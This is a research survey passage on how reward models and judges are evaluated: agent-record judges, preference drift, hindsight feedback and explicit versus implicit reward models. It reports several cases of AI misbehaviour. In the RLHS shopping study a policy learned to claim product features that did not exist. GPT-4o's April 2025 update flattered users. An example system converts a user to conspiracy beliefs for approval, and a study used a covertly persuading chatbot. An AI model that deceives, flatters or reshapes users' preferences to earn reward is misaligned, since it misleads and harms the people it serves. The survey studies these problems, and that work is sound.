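An agent's record contains its messages, its actions and their results. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompted judges on 1,302 expert-labelled records of agents using websites. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the records each judge passed as successful were failures. Training an agent on the accepted records would teach it to repeat those failures. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of a sample, so unclear tasks can't explain most of the judges' errors.

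The judges were even worse at identifying harmful side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Later judges do much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes criteria before seeing the record, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It wrongly passes 1% to 8% of failures, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge, an earlier judge. The new judge also runs on a newer language model, which may account for some of the gain.

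An evaluation can score an agent's conduct and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for would then get full marks for conduct, even though the user still has no product. A single preference label would not show this difference. *CUARewardBench* (2025) similarly labels each step as well as the final result.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with people on 97% of records, after weighting the sample to match how often the judge accepts records. Of 480 records the judge accepted, people considered 475 fully successful and five partly successful. These records came from the benchmark the judge was built for, so the 97% figure may not hold for other software.

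Explicit reward models have more trouble with agent records. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested them on 1,171 pairs in which two agents had the same request and tools. Language models supplied the labels, and people checked a sample. The best explicit model averaged 69.2% and the best prompted judge 70.0%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which appears in several earlier tests, averaged 66.5%. Accuracy depended on the number of turns:

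| Turns | Prompted judges | Explicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length. Most of the shortest records test whether an agent recognises that its tools are irrelevant or unavailable, while the longer ones involve planning and recovery from errors, so the number of turns also reflects the kind of task. Wang and colleagues report that several judges fell below chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens. Very few pairs can be that long, though, because the longest single record has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter.

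Judges made three kinds of mistake about how steps relate to each other, which a comparison of isolated replies would miss. They rewarded agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request, and for repeating a failed action without changing anything. They also overlooked a harmful final step when the earlier steps had been helpful.

Even so, an imperfect judge can be useful. Wang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2 to choose among four attempts at tasks from another benchmark. Its choices scored 52.1, compared with 49.3 for random choice and 61.5 for perfect choice. It achieved 23% of the possible gain over random choice, and the best prompted judge achieved 48%.

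### Testing length and conversation quality separately

To test the effect of length, the content that decides the preference has to stay the same. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, did this for policies by placing related exchanges before an ordinary request that made sense on its own. GPT-5 Chat's replies at the end of such conversations beat its replies to the request alone only 40% of the time, according to another language model. A similar test for a reward model would be:

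1. Choose 500 pairs of replies to self-contained requests, with several human labels per pair.
2. Place 0, 4, 16 or 64 earlier exchanges before each request. Use the same history for both replies, and use all 500 pairs at every length.
3. Have people judge a sample again with the longest histories, to check that the added exchanges don't change which reply is better.
4. Compare the reward model's accuracy at each length, pair by pair.

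A reward model that ignored the history would pass this test with identical accuracy at every length. A second test should therefore add a detail that reverses the preference, such as the nut allergy, and check whether the reward model changes its choice. The tester should vary whether the detail appears near the beginning, middle or end while keeping the total length fixed.

Finding out whether good replies add up to good conversations requires both kinds of judgment from the same people:

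1. Collect 400 requests, each with a stated goal and two possible first replies.
2. Ask judges to choose between the first replies without seeing what follows.
3. Have other people continue both versions to the end with the same policy, pursuing the stated goal.
4. In a separate session, ask the original judges to choose between the complete conversations. For half the requests, reverse the order of the two sessions.
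5. Have the judges repeat some choices of each kind, to measure how often they change their minds without new information.

A conflict occurs when a judge prefers one first reply but chooses the conversation that began with the other. Suppose this happens for 120 of the 400 requests, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4.5 points. Suppose also that judges reverse 15% of their choices of either kind when asked again. If their settled opinions about replies and conversations always matched, and their slips were independent, they would still conflict 15% of the time. With a share s of real conflicts, the expected rate is:

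0.85s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.30

This gives s = 0.21, so the better first reply leads to the worse conversation in about a fifth of cases. Some of these cases may be due to chance in a single continuation. Continuing each version several times would show whether the first reply was the cause.

The tester can then have the reward model score the complete conversations. In this example, a model that always favoured the conversation with the more popular opening would match 70% of the judges' choices from the openings alone. A reward model has to beat 70% to show that it has learned anything about the rest of the conversation.

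## From immediate judgments to judgments made weeks or months later

A judge who has read a whole conversation about dinner recipes still hasn't cooked the dinners. Someone who likes the plan on Sunday may think less of it by Friday, but a reward model trained on Sunday's judgment will keep scoring such plans highly. The later judgment might differ for five reasons:

- The person has learned the outcome. Three of the dishes took two hours to cook. A judgment made with this knowledge is a hindsight judgment.
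- Repeated exposure has changed the appeal. The assistant's jokes were charming at first and are now tiresome.
- Preferences have drifted. The person has taken up running and wants larger meals.
- The system has changed the person's preferences. After weeks of hearing the assistant praise ready-made sauces, the person has come to prefer them.
- Newer models produce different answers. Other assistants now add a shopping list, so the old plan looks bare.

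The right response depends on the reason. Developers can deal with drift by collecting fresh labels, but if the assistant itself changed what the person wants, the later judgment may be the worse guide. Each reason needs its own comparison:

| Reason | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Tell a random half of the people how the advice turned out, then have everyone judge it again on the same day |
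| Exposure | Vary at random how often people meet a style, then have everyone rate it on the same day |
| Drift | Ask people again who have not used the assistant in the meantime |
| Influence | Assign people to different assistants at random, then have everyone judge the same answers from other sources |
| Newer answers | Have the same people judge old and new answers to the same prompts on the same day |

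Exposure and influence are the hardest to separate because both result from use. If people tire of one assistant's jokes but still enjoy jokes elsewhere, exposure is the better explanation. If they stop enjoying jokes in general, the assistant has changed their preferences.

### How often people contradict themselves after three days

People also change their judgments when nothing important has happened. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, but with so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

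Some of the other 24 cases may have become ties, since the scale included "about the same". If all 24 were reversals and people's errors were independent, each judgment would differ from the person's settled opinion 20% of the time, because two judgments that each match that opinion 80% of the time agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A study could therefore find 68% agreement after six months without any lasting change in opinion, so any long-term test needs a short-term repeat for comparison.

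### Learning how the advice turned out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when judges learn the outcome before they give feedback. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't.
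2. The shopper asks the chatbot questions, then buys one of the products or none.
3. A judge compares two such conversations. With immediate feedback, the judge doesn't know whether the purchase was suitable. With hindsight feedback, the judge first sees a simulated outcome.
4. The judgments train the chatbot.

During training, a language model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge. Liang and colleagues scored the shopper's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,000 would score 0.67.

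In one version, the researchers trained a reward model on the immediate judgments and used its scores to train a small Llama policy. Satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real benefit averaged −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought an unsuitable product, since no other result scores below 0. The policy had learned to claim features the products lacked. With hindsight judgments instead, the average benefit rose to 0.18.

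Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both trained with DPO. People rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
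| Hindsight judgments | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, but their immediate ratings were almost identical and so could not be used to tell which chatbot served people better.

Both ratings came in the same session, so people had no time to change in any other way. This makes the result good evidence about outcomes, but not about changes over weeks or months. The outcome was also unusually clear, because the researchers told people what to look for and the product either had it or didn't. Few users who ask for career advice will get such a definite answer.

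Simulated outcomes can help even when they are inaccurate. The simulator predicts the result without relying on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When the researchers used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, the predictions were worse, but the average benefit was still 0.12.

How long a follow-up should last depends on when the benefits arrive. Liang and colleagues bound the error from stopping early, assuming later benefits count for less. Suppose benefits arrive weekly, each between 0 and 1, and each week counts 90% as much as the week before. Stopping after five weeks can miss up to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the largest possible total, while stopping after 21 weeks can miss up to 11%.

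### When the appeal wears off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on repeated exposure. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal representation. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and talked about themselves to build a relationship, while the coldest were formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

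After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Users rated the two kinds about equally helpful, and this did not change reliably over the month.

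Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this, in that the preference shrank over time, but it did not reverse. A reward model trained on first impressions would still have picked the more engaging style at session 20, but with too much confidence. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but it may well have levelled off first.

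Each person also rated only one version. Someone who has talked to a formal assistant for a month may have adjusted to it but might still choose a warmer one if offered both. Asking participants to compare the versions side by side in the last week would test this.

It is also unclear which later measure a developer should use. Over the month, people reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this rose faster with the warmer versions. They also felt less understood. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A developer who replaced immediate ratings with a measure of how much people want to come back could favour the warm versions more, even as people enjoyed them less. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

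Two studies show that a system's appeal can also grow over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition found a chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, over successive sessions. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), the average helpfulness rating of a companion agent rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while people wrote shorter messages. Some of the increase may come from people learning how to use the system. An equal rise in every condition wouldn't change which condition people prefer, so a reward model's rankings could stay correct throughout.

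### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how immediate approval can mislead a developer. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the problem, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on relying too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in future.

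The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Most of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update.

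The case shows that a reward signal and a user trial can both miss the same fault, because both depend on what people like at the time. It is weaker evidence about how judgments change over time, because the problem was clear within three days and neither account reports whether the users who first liked the update later changed their minds. The experts may have had a different standard from the users all along.

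### Giving recent judgments more weight

If preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the system, old labels become misleading and recent ones deserve more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a weight to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone made the judgment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest judgments have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, judgments 10 steps older have a weight of 0.60, and those 50 steps older have 0.08. This weighting reduces the effective amount of data, since 100 steps with equal numbers of judgments have about the same total weight as 20 such steps at full weight.

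Son and colleagues apply this loss to DPO and call the method NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO. They tested how well the resulting implicit reward model ranked pairs by the newest standard. All the drift was simulated:

- They took survey answers from the United States and gradually blended them into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO stayed above 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO fell to around 55%.
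- They labelled earlier pairs with one reward model and later pairs with another. NS-DPO's advantage was largest when the switch came late and affected most pairs.
- They changed the labels on harmlessness data from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary methods reached about 20 points in the most extreme cases. But when 70% or fewer of the pairs changed labels, it generally did about as well as ordinary DPO. Real preferences would have to change a great deal for the method to make much difference.

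Choosing γ is also easier in a simulation. The theory's recommended value depends on how far preferences have drifted in total, which a developer rarely knows. In the harmlessness experiment, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which they had chosen themselves.

A single discount also reduces the weight of old judgments that are still right. Someone who now wants longer explanations probably still wants accurate ones. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only what has changed. Their system uses a small reward model to choose which of several language models' responses to show a user. It tracks its confidence along each direction in a space of learned features, and keeps a running average of its recent errors for each user:

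new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose the average prediction error for a user is 0.1. The system predicts a rating of 0.8, but the user gives 0.3. This error of 0.5 raises the average to 0.38. PEARL then becomes more likely to show this user responses it is unsure about. It also lowers its confidence along the direction where the error occurred, but not in unrelated directions.

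On ratings from PRISM, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher under moderate drift than a simple method that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simple method. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers imposed the drift by flipping some users' preferences. Neither PEARL nor NS-DPO provides evidence about how quickly people's preferences between chatbot answers really change.

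### Whose preferences count when the system changes them

Methods that favour recent judgments assume that the newest preferences are the right ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this assumption. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now and gives it a score of −100. But the first showing would turn him into a believer who scores it at +100. After three showings, the total depends on which Bob is judging:

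| Whose scores count | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob before he was influenced | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 |
| Bob afterwards | +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will therefore convert him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find a weakness in each:

| Rule | Main weakness |
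|---|---|
| Use the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Use their final preferences | Ignores every objection they had earlier |
| Use their initial preferences | Can lock them in, even after the person has good reason to change |
| Use the preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
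| Use their preferences at each moment, but forbid any influence on them | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| Judge each step alone, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Use one privileged set of preferences, such as those free of bias | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to inaction | May permit nothing but inaction |

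The main argument for favouring later preferences is that people refine their views as they learn. The argument for favouring earlier ones is that manipulation may have shaped the later ones. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then one evening orders a burger. She made the earlier request for exactly this situation, but obeying it means overruling her current one.

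Nobody can directly observe Alice's reflective preferences, meaning what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. A developer who turns to them for a solution therefore has to decide what counts as clear thinking. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation they represent. Preference data alone therefore can't determine whether the influence was good. For example, if the system had helped Bob to overcome a harmful habit that he at first wanted to keep, many people would favour his later preferences over his earlier ones.

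The shopping experiment avoids most of this dispute because the shoppers learned a fact while their requirement stayed the same. The case for trusting later judgments over immediate ones is strongest when people have gained information and their goals have not changed.

Influence can also mislead anyone testing a reward model. Once Bob is a believer, a reward model retrained on his new choices can predict them very well, so high accuracy on recent labels doesn't show that the system didn't change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not undo the influence. Detecting it requires comparing users with people who did not use the system.

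### How large slow influence is

Carroll and colleagues use theory and invented examples, so they don't show how much assistants influence people in practice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this for one topic in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for 3,160 people and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that subtly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

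One group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the first group shifted by 1 percentage point and the second by 21.

Low exposure explains part of the difference. Only 60% of people in the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. If the covert arguments affected only those people, the average effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

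A side experiment shows that some influence lasts. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift was 0.101.

These results are reassuring about covert arguments on a subject that seldom comes up, but they may not apply to an assistant's style, which people encounter in every reply. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100, compared with relationship-avoiding versions. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

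Other experiments also suggest that using AI changes what people choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to pick an AI over a human next time. They chose right after the conversation, so the effect could be brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which included a three-week study with 12 sessions, reports a harm to how people experience human interaction, which ratings of the AI alone would not measure.

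### Asking the same people again

There is very little direct evidence on how well a trained reward model predicts judgments made months later. None of these studies froze a reward model trained on people's judgments, waited months and compared its scores with new judgments from the same people. The shopping experiment comes closest, but its hindsight ratings came minutes later. The four- and eight-week experiments measured changes in people but did not test a reward model, and the drift methods relied on simulated changes.

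A direct test could run for six months. The tester would recruit 600 people, keep their judgments out of training, and freeze the reward model. After day 3, the tester would randomly assign a third of the people to start using assistant X, a third to start using assistant Y, and a third to use neither.

| Time | What everyone does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Judges 30 pairs from other assistants | Immediate preferences |
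| Day 3 | Judges 10 of the pairs again | Ordinary inconsistency |
| Week 4 | Judges 10 different pairs again | Early changes |
| Week 26 | Judges the last 10 pairs again, plus 10 pairs of new models' answers to the same prompts | Drift, influence and the effect of newer answers |

Suppose people repeat their earlier choices 80% of the time on day 3. If a share s of their settled preferences has reversed by week 26, the expected agreement is:

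0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s

If the group without an assistant agrees with its earlier choices 74% of the time, s is 0.10, which means drift would have reversed about a tenth of preferences. If the users of X agree with theirs 68% of the time, s is 0.20, so using X would have raised that share to a fifth. With 2,000 repeated judgments per group, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference in agreement is about plus or minus 3 points, and wider if each person's answers tend to change together.

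The tester then checks the reward model against both sets of labels for the repeated pairs. Ordinary inconsistency should not make its accuracy lower on the new labels, because both sets are equally noisy. If accuracy falls from 72% on the old labels to 65% on the new ones, the preferences have probably moved away from what the model learned.

### Collecting delayed labels

Repeating a judgment doesn't show how advice turned out, because people may never have followed it. Asking users a month later has a different problem, since they know the result of the answer they received but not of the one they didn't. Random assignment solves this:

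1. Choose requests with results that people can report, such as a study plan or a household budget.
2. Draw two answers to each request and score them with the frozen reward model.
3. Show each user one of their two answers, chosen at random.
4. Ask for a rating at once, after a week and after a month.
5. At each date, subtract the average rating of the lower-scoring answers from that of the higher-scoring ones.

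Both groups have the same mix of requests, so offsets between prompts don't affect the comparison. Suppose users rate the higher-scoring answers 0.5 points above the others at first and 0.1 points above them after a month. With 400 users in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point, each difference has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.14. The reward model clearly predicted first impressions, but any lasting advantage is too small to distinguish from zero.

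If people who got bad advice stop using the service without giving a later rating, the ratings that remain will look too good. The tester should contact everyone who received an answer, including those who left, and report the response rate for each group.

### Splitting the data by date

The easiest test uses existing data. The developer trains a reward model on judgments made before a certain date and tests it on later ones. An ordinary random split doesn't test generalisation over time, because the training and test pairs come from the same months and the same language models.

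Reward models may be less accurate on newer models' answers because the Bradley–Terry loss gives no weight to pairs that are missing from the training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model's dependence on its training data matters more when developers repeatedly update the policy and collect new answers from it. In the ideal case, a model that compares two answers directly would avoid this dependence, but with limited data it may not. This argument is about the method, and how much the dependence matters in practice over months has yet to be measured.

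Suppose a developer trains a reward model on judgments from 2025 and gets these results:

| Test pairs | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from 2025 | Original | 75% |
| The same pairs | New, from June 2026 | 71% |
| New pairs from June 2026 | New, from June 2026 | 64% |

The first drop, of 4 points, comes from changed judgments, if the annotators are comparable and the number of labels per pair is the same. The other 7 points come from the new pairs. If a comparison model trained on the same number of judgments from early 2026 scores 68% on those pairs, newer training data would recover 4 of the 7 points. The remaining 3 are probably lost because the new pairs are harder to predict.

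New pairs usually contain both new prompts and new answers. To separate their effects, the developer can have current language models answer the 2025 prompts and ask today's annotators to compare the answers. If the reward model's accuracy is still about 64%, the new answers are the main problem.

The date limit has to apply to everything that went into the reward model. A base model released in mid-2026 may have been pretrained on the later prompts or on discussions of the newer assistants. The developer should therefore start from a base model that predates the split, tune it on late 2025 data, and use the 2026 test set only once.

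## Training choices that change how well a reward model transfers

Developers can make some reward model failures less likely through the kind of model they train, the data they collect and how they fit the model to that data. If they already have examples from the setting where they plan to use it, they can also adapt the model to those examples.

### Explicit or implicit scores

Training a policy with DPO also produces an implicit reward model, without a separate training run. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether it works as well as an explicit one. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets and evaluated them on five others. On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, nearly a tie. On the other datasets it won more than 90%, and the implicit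 models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

The researchers also used each kind of reward model to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO. The policy trained on the explicit model's labels beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the implicit model's labels did so in 11.1%.

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how each kind of model learns from a pair. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training leaves the internal representations unchanged. Write h for the representation of a whole answer, h⁺ for the preferred answer in a training pair and h⁻ for the rejected one. One training step then changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to:

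h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's. Representations capture meaning, so this can work even if the two answers share no words.

An implicit model's score depends on the probability of each word. Suppose a model can answer only "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", each with a probability of 25%, and is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". If training raises the raw score behind "Yes" by 2, lowers the one behind "No" by 2, and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become 78% for "Yes", 1% for "No" and 10.5% each for "Sure" and "Never". "Sure" and "Never" still score the same, so the model can't tell which is better. An explicit model whose representations group "Sure" with "Yes" would rank them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-word answers, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on words missing from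 its training data.

Longer answers can make transfer worse, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. In the key experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored 2%, almost always preferring the wrong answer.

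They then ran a more realistic comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
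| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Another maths test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The third row is an exception, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. One of its three test sets is the maths part of RewardBench, where a solution's format reveals whether it is correct, so sensitivity to surface wording may have helped there. The first row differs from the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data, which suggests the size of the gap depends on the training settings.

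Difficulty in writing answers doesn't explain the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. An older explanation was that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit ones, although they couldn't produce a single valid route.

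For a developer who expects new wording, an explicit model is the safer choice. It costs one extra training run.

### Written judgments and rubrics

Generative reward models can reason about an answer before judging it, which might help on unfamiliar inputs. In tests by Razin and colleagues, the simplest generative version, which uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, behaved much like an explicit reward model.

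Size seems to matter for generative reward models, which write out a full judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared generative and explicit models on seven benchmarks. Explicit models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A developer limited to a small reward model may therefore be better off with an explicit one.

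Training a generative model on a few domains helps only a little in others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a specialist judge for each of three domains and then combines their skills in one model. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, which are outside those domains, the combined model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the starting model and 58.1% for a model trained on all three domains at once. On creative writing, the combined model scored 5.3 points higher than the jointly trained one at picking the best of several answers, but 2.8 points lower on pairs.

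*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) provides stronger evidence for generative models, though on a related task. It studied value models, which predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out. A generative value model had a modestly lower squared error than an ordinary one on problems like those in training, and less than half the ordinary model's error on a harder maths competition. These problems had definite answers, so the advantage may not carry over to matters of taste.

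A more accurate judge may also fail to produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy guided by a specially trained judge reached a quality rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy guided by an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy guided by the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout. In a separate comparison of judges saved at different stages of training, the most accurate one didn't produce the best policy.

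Rubrics put part of the standard into text. If a company decides that medical answers must now mention drug interactions, it can add a criterion the same day, whereas an ordinary reward model would need new preference pairs. This makes rubrics useful when the standard changes and people can state the new one. They help less with unfamiliar content, because the language model that checks the criteria must still understand the answer, and a rubric can leave out qualities that nobody thought to list. Rubrics also require one or more extra language model calls for every answer.

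### Comparing two answers at once

Most reward models score one answer at a time. A pairwise model reads two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that such a model should depend less on which answers were in the training data.

The argument applies when no single set of scores can reproduce people's preferences. The paper describes three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups are equal in size, two-thirds of people prefer B to A, two-thirds prefer C to B, and two-thirds prefer A to C. Suppose the source data mostly compare A with B and B with C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.69 above A and C about 0.69 above B, so C is nearly 1.39 above A. The reward model then predicts that almost 80% of people prefer C to A, when only a third do. If the data had mostly compared other pairs, the scores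 would have been different. A pairwise model can learn the correct proportion for each pair separately.

If preferences do fit the Bradley–Terry model, this advantage disappears, because with enough data on every pair, the best scores are the same whatever the mix. A pairwise model also has to extrapolate if nobody compared A with C. The paper's experiments compare policies that summarise text, so they don't test whether the pairwise model transfers better.

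Using pairwise models also takes more compute. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 evaluations with an ordinary reward model, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel out bias toward the answer that comes first.

### More data and more varied data

The largest public effort to scale up the data is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces the Skywork models that appear in many of the tests above. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People checked some of the labels, and language models used those checks to guide labelling at scale. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven benchmarks.

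This is a large gain for a model that needs little compute to run, but the amount, variety and quality of the data all changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment by Zeng and colleagues on mixed subjects is better evidence for the effect of variety, because it kept the amount of data fixed. Scale didn't remove every shortcut either, as the 8-billion-parameter models in this family still often favour answers that repeat a user's mistake.

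*WorldPM* (2025) shows which abilities improve with scale. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums, and found three patterns:

- The ability to spot deceptive answers improved steadily with more data and larger models.
- Accuracy on questions with definite answers improved only in the larger models.
- Accuracy on subjective preferences, judged by a few people or AI systems, showed no trend.

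The last result makes sense if the judges disagree with forum users, or with one another. A model can't learn what a particular group of doctors wants from more forum votes. But forum data can provide a better starting point. When the researchers fine-tuned WorldPM on smaller preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, it generally transferred better, and gained more than 5% on many of the subtasks they considered most important.

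### Pairs that vary one feature

Developers can also add pairs that counter a known shortcut. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 7,000 of 10,000 source pairs. If developers add 4,000 pairs in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one, the preferred answer is longer in 7,000 of 14,000 pairs, so length alone no longer predicts the label. Adding 10,000 such pairs instead of 4,000 would lower the share to 35%, and the reward model could learn to penalise length, as several recent ones do.

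Another method avoids this balancing act. Take an answer, change only the feature that shouldn't matter, and label the two versions as equally good. With d as the difference between their scores, the loss for the pair is:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest when d is 0, so training pushes the two scores together. But the edit must leave quality unchanged. An editor who lengthens an answer may also make it clearer, and the pair would then teach the reward model to ignore clarity.

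Edited pairs are best suited to correcting a shortcut that a test has already found. The developer should then test for other shortcuts, because a policy may exploit those instead, as it did after Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model.

### Keeping the pretrained representations

Fine-tuning on one dataset can damage general knowledge that the language model gained in pretraining. Representation anchoring, the method from Le and colleagues, tries to prevent this. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

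loss = preference loss + λ × [D(y₁) + D(y₂)]

D(y) is the squared difference between the two models' final-layer representations of answer y, averaged over all its tokens. The strength λ is 0.0001. The developer discards the frozen copy after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to use. In a representative run, training took 14% longer.

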